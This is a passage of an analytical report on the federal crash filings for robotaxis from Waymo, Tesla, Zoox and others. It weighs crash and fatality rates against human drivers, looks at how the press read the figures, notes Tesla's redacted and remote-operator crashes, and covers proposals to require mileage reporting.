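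Jang's 42% figure concerns how bad crashes are, not how often they happen, so it doesn't mean that 42% of Waymo's safety advantage is an illusion. The IIHS data allow a rough estimate of how empty cars affect the injury rate. Of Waymo's 64 crashes, 31 involved an empty car. Counting crashes of unknown severity as injuries for both Waymo and human drivers, Waymo's rate was 75% below the human one. It would have been 66% below if the empty cars had produced injuries as often as the occupied ones. Waymo adds that its air bags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that the reduction in air bag crashes is about as large as the reduction in injuries.

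The other bias makes robotaxis look worse, because their fleets tow even lightly damaged cars. Jang found 791 crashes in which a tow truck took only the automated vehicle and 159 in which one took the other vehicle. Treating every tow as a sign of a serious crash makes backing crashes appear ten times as common among automated vehicles as among human drivers, but counting only tows of the other vehicle leaves no serious backing crashes.

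### Which roads and which drivers?

In January 2026, six months before the IIHS study, Zipper (2026) collected academics' main objections in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's transportation technology center, said the comparison with human driving was unfair because Waymos had mostly kept to urban streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Liu also wanted raw data and an unbiased analysis.

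Both the IIHS study and Waymo's page leave freeways out of the human figures, which addresses much of the objection about roads, but not all of it. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of the human ones, and nobody has the mileage by speed limit needed to adjust for this properly. Waymo publishes its mileage by location along with its list of crashes, so outsiders can rework the comparison.

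Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, objected that a software update could make the cars worse overnight, and suggested resetting the mileage count after each major update. Waymo replies that pooling versions is normal in vehicle safety research and that splitting the data would leave too few crashes to compare. The yearly figures show no sign that safety worsened up to 2024, when the IIHS rate was 1.18, down from 1.75 the year before. But a fault that lasted a few weeks could easily go unnoticed in an average over millions of miles.

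Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's robotics center, argued that safety claims should include information on the remote staff who help the cars. Waymo pointed to an outside audit of its remote assistance program. The crash rates already reflect any help the staff gave, so her objection doesn't undermine the past record, but that record might not hold if the fleet grew faster than the staff.

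People also disagree about which human drivers Waymo should be compared with. The average includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers, so beating it is a fairly modest achievement. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes two higher standards. One is Waymo's model of a driver who is always alert and watching the road. The other is Koopman's "careful and competent" driver, who also slows down when the surroundings call for it. Crash rates can't show whether a driver who met the second standard would have been going 17 mph past a chaotic school drop-off, as the car was in the Santa Monica case involving a child.

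Nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so no one can calculate their crash rate. Insurance data at least allow a comparison with newer cars, which tend to have better safety features. The insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The study doesn't depend on crashes being reported to the police, but Waymo helped produce it.

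In July 2026, a report from Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans put Waymo's rate of crashes with serious injury or death at 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire drivers. The researchers later retracted the safety analysis over discrepancies in the city's data, according to an editor's note on Nessen (2026), *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*. The analysis had compared three Waymo crashes nationwide with 16 in New York. Miller (2026) pointed out in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* that one of the three was the January 2025 crash in San Francisco, where the Waymo was empty and waiting at a red light. Even with sound city data, three crashes would have been compatible with a true Waymo rate anywhere from a fifth of the observed rate to almost three times that rate.

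### Can the miles so far settle the death rate?

The critics' case is strongest on deaths, though not for the reason Zipper gave. At the time of Zipper's article, Waymo had driven 127 million miles and been involved in two fatal crashes, or one per 64 million miles. Zipper compared this with one death per 80 million miles for American drivers and concluded, citing the Berkeley researcher Matthew Raifman, that Waymo's death rate was higher.

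Zipper used miles per death for humans but miles per involvement in a fatal crash for Waymo. If two cars each drive 100,000 miles and then collide, killing one person, they have driven 200,000 miles per death but only 100,000 miles per involvement. Kelsey Piper made this point in The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* and put the comparable human figure at 56 million miles per involvement, slightly worse than Waymo's. Koopman prefers to divide each death among the vehicles in the crash, which gave Waymo 0.47 deaths, compared with about 1.6 expected for a human fleet.

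More recent mileage allows a better test. On the surface streets that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 271 million miles up to June 2026 would have produced about six fatal crashes. Two are known from that period (the death in Dallas came later). A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. The data are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 96% below the human rate to 20% above it.

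The record on deaths is encouraging but inconclusive, and Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven enough miles. Piper argues that the air bag and serious-injury figures already justify a confident prediction about deaths. That seems right about the direction, but the 95% reduction in serious crashes may not carry over to deaths. Waymo counts only three crashes with a serious injury or death, and the two fatal ones are probably among them. The Waymo doesn't appear to have been at fault in either, and even a perfect driver can do little to avoid being hit by a speeding car at a red light.

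The number of additional miles needed depends on how much safer Waymo is. If its true rate of fatal crashes is a third of the human rate, as the count so far would suggest, about 410 million miles should be enough to rule out that the two rates are equal at the usual 95% level. If its rate is half the human rate, it would take about 730 million miles, and if Waymo is only 20% safer, more than 4 billion. Koopman's estimate is 2 billion.

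Koopman estimated in an earlier post, *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, that Waymo would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show it was no worse than an average driver. The fleet has since grown far faster than Koopman assumed. It drove about 15 million miles a month in the first half of 2026, and at that pace its total would pass 410 million miles in spring 2027 and 2 billion in late 2035.

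## Can the filings rank Waymo against its rivals, and how have the press and competitors used them?

Nobody can rank robotaxi companies from the filings alone, because the General Order doesn't require companies to report mileage or fleet size, and Waymo's rivals publish little or no mileage of their own, as Teoh and colleagues note. Outside estimates of Tesla's mileage allow a rough comparison between Tesla and Waymo, and it favors Waymo.

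A much-repeated count shows how misleading the raw numbers are. In the first half of 2026, Waymo had 697 reports in NHTSA's data and Tesla had 18. The count probably comes from an article in Torque News by Noah Washington, which also lists 41 reports from Avride and 32 from Zoox. (Washington puts the total for the four companies at 825, but these figures add up to 788.)

When Electrek repeated the Waymo and Tesla figures in June 2026, it noted that Tesla's supporters saw the gap as a safety win. Waymo had filed 39 times as many reports, but it had more than 100 times as many cars. Its fleet was about 3,000 robotaxis at the time. Tesla had about 26 active ones in three Texas cities, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026).

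Even Waymo's total depends on which file a journalist uses. In autumn 2025, Electrek gave it as 1,267, nearly twice the later figure of 697. The larger number presumably goes back to 2021, while the smaller one covers only the file that NHTSA started in June 2025.

### Why the counts aren't comparable

Lin, Guo and colleagues argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) that a reporting scheme can record events accurately and still not support comparisons. A crash count depends on how well a system drives, how much it drives, and where.

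The crashes also differ in severity. Here is how many of each company's crashes from 2021 to 2024 Teoh and colleagues counted as police-reportable, including the maybes:

| | Reported crashes | Police-reportable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 488 | 89 | 18% |
| Cruise | 141 | 50 | 35% |
| Zoox | 53 | 10 | 19% |

Waymo reported 3.5 times as many crashes as Cruise, but only 1.8 times as many police-reportable ones. In 2023, the last year in which Cruise ran driverless cars, those cars had 38 police-reportable crashes and Waymo's had 16. These counts aren't crash rates, because they don't account for how far each company's cars drove. The table shows that a higher share of Cruise's crashes were police-reportable, but that doesn't prove Cruise drove worse either, since a company can have a high share simply because it has few minor crashes.

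Some fleets carry safety drivers, who can prevent crashes that the software would have caused but can also add to the injury count by getting hurt themselves. Understanding AI found five Zoox crashes with injuries between August 2025 and mid-March 2026, and in two of them Zoox staff were among those who reported being hurt. Safety drivers can also cause crashes. In Atlanta, a safety driver for the shuttle company May Mobility fell asleep with a hand on the steering wheel, which stopped the car from steering, and it hit a fire hydrant.

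A comparison of only driverless cars also has to account for the fact that Waymo and Cruise filled in the driver field differently. Jang found that counting crashes with "remote operator" in that field, as well as those with "None", raises the 2021–2024 total for companies other than Waymo from one to 121.

### Tesla's redacted narratives

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025 and soon had to report crashes. It withheld the narratives of the first three, according to Electrek's *Tesla is trying to hide 3 Robotaxi accidents*, and continued to withhold narratives for most of a year. Each report carried the same notice that the text might contain confidential business information. The public could still see what each car had collided with, its speed and the worst injury, but not how the crash had happened. Waymo, Zoox, Avride and May Mobility filed readable narratives.

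Tesla argued that it would "suffer financial harm" if the data became public, because competitors could use them to assess its progress, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. Washington objected that Waymo and Zoox compete in the same market and publish their narratives without apparent harm. In 2023, before Tesla had robotaxis, Missy Cummings told a House subcommittee that companies seemed to be redacting more than confidential business information.

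In May 2026, Tesla refiled its older reports with the narratives visible, so readers can now test the argument. The 17 accounts are short and reveal nothing about how the software works. In eight, another road user ran into the Tesla; one was a pedicab that clipped its mirror at a red light. In another eight, the Tesla touched something stationary: a fence, a chain, a trailer hitch, a parked tow truck, an electrical pole, a construction barricade and, twice, a curb. The remaining crash involved a dog, which ran off.

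Electrek concluded that most of Tesla's 17 crashes were not the automated system's fault. This is fair, since a remote employee was driving in two of the eight collisions with stationary objects. In July it also described most of the crashes as human drivers rear-ending or sideswiping the Tesla, as happens to Waymo, but at most eight of the 17 fit that description. The remote employees' crashes should still count against Tesla as a robotaxi operator, even if they don't count against its software.

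The release covered only the robotaxis. In mid-2026, ArenaEV's *Inside Tesla's redacted record crash surge* reported that Tesla had redacted the narratives in 99.9% of 3,763 crash reports. Nearly all of those reports must concern driver assistance in customers' cars, since Tesla had reported only about 20 robotaxi crashes.

### Who was driving the Tesla?

The narratives did reveal that a remote employee sometimes takes over and drives a Tesla robotaxi when it gets stuck, which a competitor might like to know. In July 2025, one of these employees drove a car up a curb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. In May 2026, a third hit a hidden tree stump while getting a car out of a dead-end street in Houston.

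*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter very critical of Tesla, reports five such crashes by November. In two of the five reports, Tesla had not listed a remote operator in the field for the driver, so only the narrative showed that one was driving. In all five, Tesla had marked the automated system as "verified engaged". A reader who used only the form's fields would have blamed the software for crashes that a person caused.

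Waymo says it does not drive its cars remotely. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Ed Markey, it said its remote staff give guidance, which the car can accept or reject. Waymo described one exception, a tool for moving a stuck car out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, which it says "has never been used outside of training". Waymo has a commercial interest in distinguishing guidance from driving, but the filings are consistent with its claim. In more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Motorhead found no account of a remote operator driving at the time of a crash. However, the companies wrote the accounts in those reports themselves, and Waymo's often omit facts such as whether police attended.

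Electrek pointed out, correctly, that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. But the order collects only crashes, so this doesn't show how often remote interventions fail. If Tesla's remote staff had safely rescued a thousand cars, none of those rescues would appear in the reports.

### How journalists have read the filings

Some news reports lead with a total, as Bloomberg Government did in its 2026 headline, *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months*. Readers can't tell from the total alone whether 14 crashes is a lot.

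Timothy B. Lee's newsletter Understanding AI has taken the opposite approach and reviewed Waymo's worst crashes one by one. The latest edition, from spring 2026, sorts the 78 injury and air bag crashes that Kai Williams found in the filings:

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
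| Another vehicle or a bicycle hit a moving Waymo | 12 |
| Nothing hit the Waymo | 2 |
| Fault mixed or unclear | 4 |

The review found that when Waymo made a mistake, it had usually stopped in the wrong place or for too long. The worst case was the freeway crash that sent a pickup truck through a railing. A routing error had taken a Waymo that wasn't cleared for freeways onto US 101, where it stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp. Four vehicles got around it safely before the crash. In Scottsdale, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which ran over the teenager's foot and then stayed on it for more than eight minutes. Two other Waymos may have braked for no reason before another car hit each of them from behind.

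This is the most informative press reading because it identifies a specific weakness that neither a total nor a crash rate would reveal. It is less reliable for judging fault. An earlier edition, Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*, warned that in most cases only Waymo's side of the story was available. Thirteen of the 48 rear-end crashes involved a moving Waymo, and the reports often don't say how hard it had braked. The review also leaves out crashes in which no one was injured and no air bag deployed, such as Waymo's collisions with gates and chains.

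The edition before that, Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*, looked at 45 crashes and reached a similar conclusion. The crash most clearly attributable to Waymo was a mechanical failure in Austin, where a front wheel came off.

### Does Tesla crash more often than Waymo?

In autumn 2025, Electrek tried to use the filings to compare Tesla's crash rate with Waymo's. Tesla had just announced that its robotaxis had driven 250,000 miles, and NHTSA's file listed four crashes involving them, or one per 62,500 miles. Electrek compared this with Waymo's 1,267 crashes. Waymo had driven 127 million driverless miles by September, which works out to about one crash per 100,000 miles. TechSpot repeated the Tesla rate.

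Four crashes are too few for a firm conclusion, since the true rate could have been anywhere from one per 24,000 miles to one per 230,000. The mileage was also more up to date than the crash file. Tesla's narratives later showed seven crashes by the end of September, which would make the rate one per 36,000 miles or worse.

The comparison was unfair to Waymo in other ways too. Many of its 1,267 crashes were reported under the stricter rules that applied before June 2025. Some happened with a safety driver aboard, and Waymo's published mileage total excludes those miles. Tesla still had a safety monitor in every car.

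In February 2026, Electrek estimated that Tesla's cars crashed once every 57,000 miles, which it called almost four times the human rate (Fortune, 2026). Electrek divided about 800,000 miles by 14 crashes. The mileage was extrapolated from 700,000 paid miles through November, according to another Fortune article (2026). If Tesla's cars also drove without paying passengers, the estimated crash rate was too high.

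The figure for human drivers, one minor collision per 229,000 miles, came from Tesla's own safety reports. It is a poor match for the federal filings, which include the incidents with the pedicab and the dog. The calculation therefore doesn't show that Tesla's robotaxis crashed more often than human drivers, though they may well have.

More recent figures allow a fairer comparison because both companies were filing under the current rules. Motorhead counted 24 crashes of Teslas with no safety monitor in nearly 2 million miles through September 2026, about one per 80,000 miles. Waymo's driverless total rose from 96 million miles in June 2025 to 170 million in December, and Waymo now gives 271 million for June 2026. If the count of 697 crashes runs to about April, Waymo reported roughly one per 200,000 miles. Tesla's rate therefore appears to be more than twice Waymo's.

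Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large, even with only 24 Tesla crashes. Waymo's count still includes cars with safety drivers, which makes its rate look worse than it is. But the companies drove in different places, and the Tesla mileage comes from a critic. The calculation also counts a crash that scrapes a bumper the same as one that sends someone to the hospital, so it doesn't show which company's cars are more dangerous.

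Tesla's admirers also interpret the filings. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month*, reported that the filing for mid-June to mid-July 2026 listed only two incidents, and that in both a human driver hit a stopped or parked Tesla. This is good news for Tesla but weak evidence, because a fleet that causes one crash a month on average will still go a month without causing any about 37% of the time. Motorhead then counted nine driverless Tesla crashes in August and six in September.

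### Proposals to change the data

Mileage reporting would be a fairly simple remedy for most of these problems. In its April 2026 comment to NHTSA on renewing the order, IIHS (2026) proposed that companies report their mileage every month, by location. Teoh and colleagues would also split the mileage by whether the car had a human driver, in the vehicle or remote, which would deal with the problem of safety drivers.

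IIHS also wants NHTSA to stop companies from redacting entire narratives, to keep one record per crash, and to distinguish remote driving from remote assistance. The last change would have made Tesla's remote-driving crashes easier to spot, if Tesla had filled in the field correctly.

Consumer Reports (2026) argued that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential, though it did not ask for mileage. It also wanted any company that can monitor its vehicles to have a duty to find and report their crashes. Its example was Ford, which learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later. This matters for comparisons because a company that doesn't look for crashes will have fewer to report.

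The car industry agrees that the data are poor but draws a different conclusion. In its *Public Comments* (2026), the Alliance for Automotive Innovation complained that the figures are less useful because they aren't adjusted for the number of vehicles or miles. Yet it didn't recommend mileage reporting. It asked NHTSA to drop Level 2 systems from the order, stop requiring reports of ADS crashes with less than $1,000 of damage, and shorten the 30-second window to five seconds. The Alliance, whose members include carmakers and developers of automated vehicles, said it would support a national data repository if states and cities could no longer demand separate reports.

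In its May 2026 notice, NHTSA turned down the request for mileage. It said that it had not designed the order for comparisons and that adding mileage would change the order's focus and increase the burden on companies. Investigators can still ask a company for its mileage when they follow up on a crash.

The point about focus is reasonable for an agency looking for defects, but the one about burden is less convincing for robotaxi companies, which run their own fleets and presumably know how far they drive. Waymo already publishes its mileage by city. Manufacturers of private cars with Level 2 systems would find it harder to report mileage, but NHTSA could limit the requirement to ADS fleets.

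NHTSA said federal law prevents it from releasing confidential business information, but that it would keep reviewing what companies had marked as confidential to see whether it could publish more. It also promised to consider presenting the data in ways that would help the public, though it noted that research is not the order's main purpose. The planned rulemaking to turn the order into a regulation may give IIHS and the others another chance to ask for mileage data.
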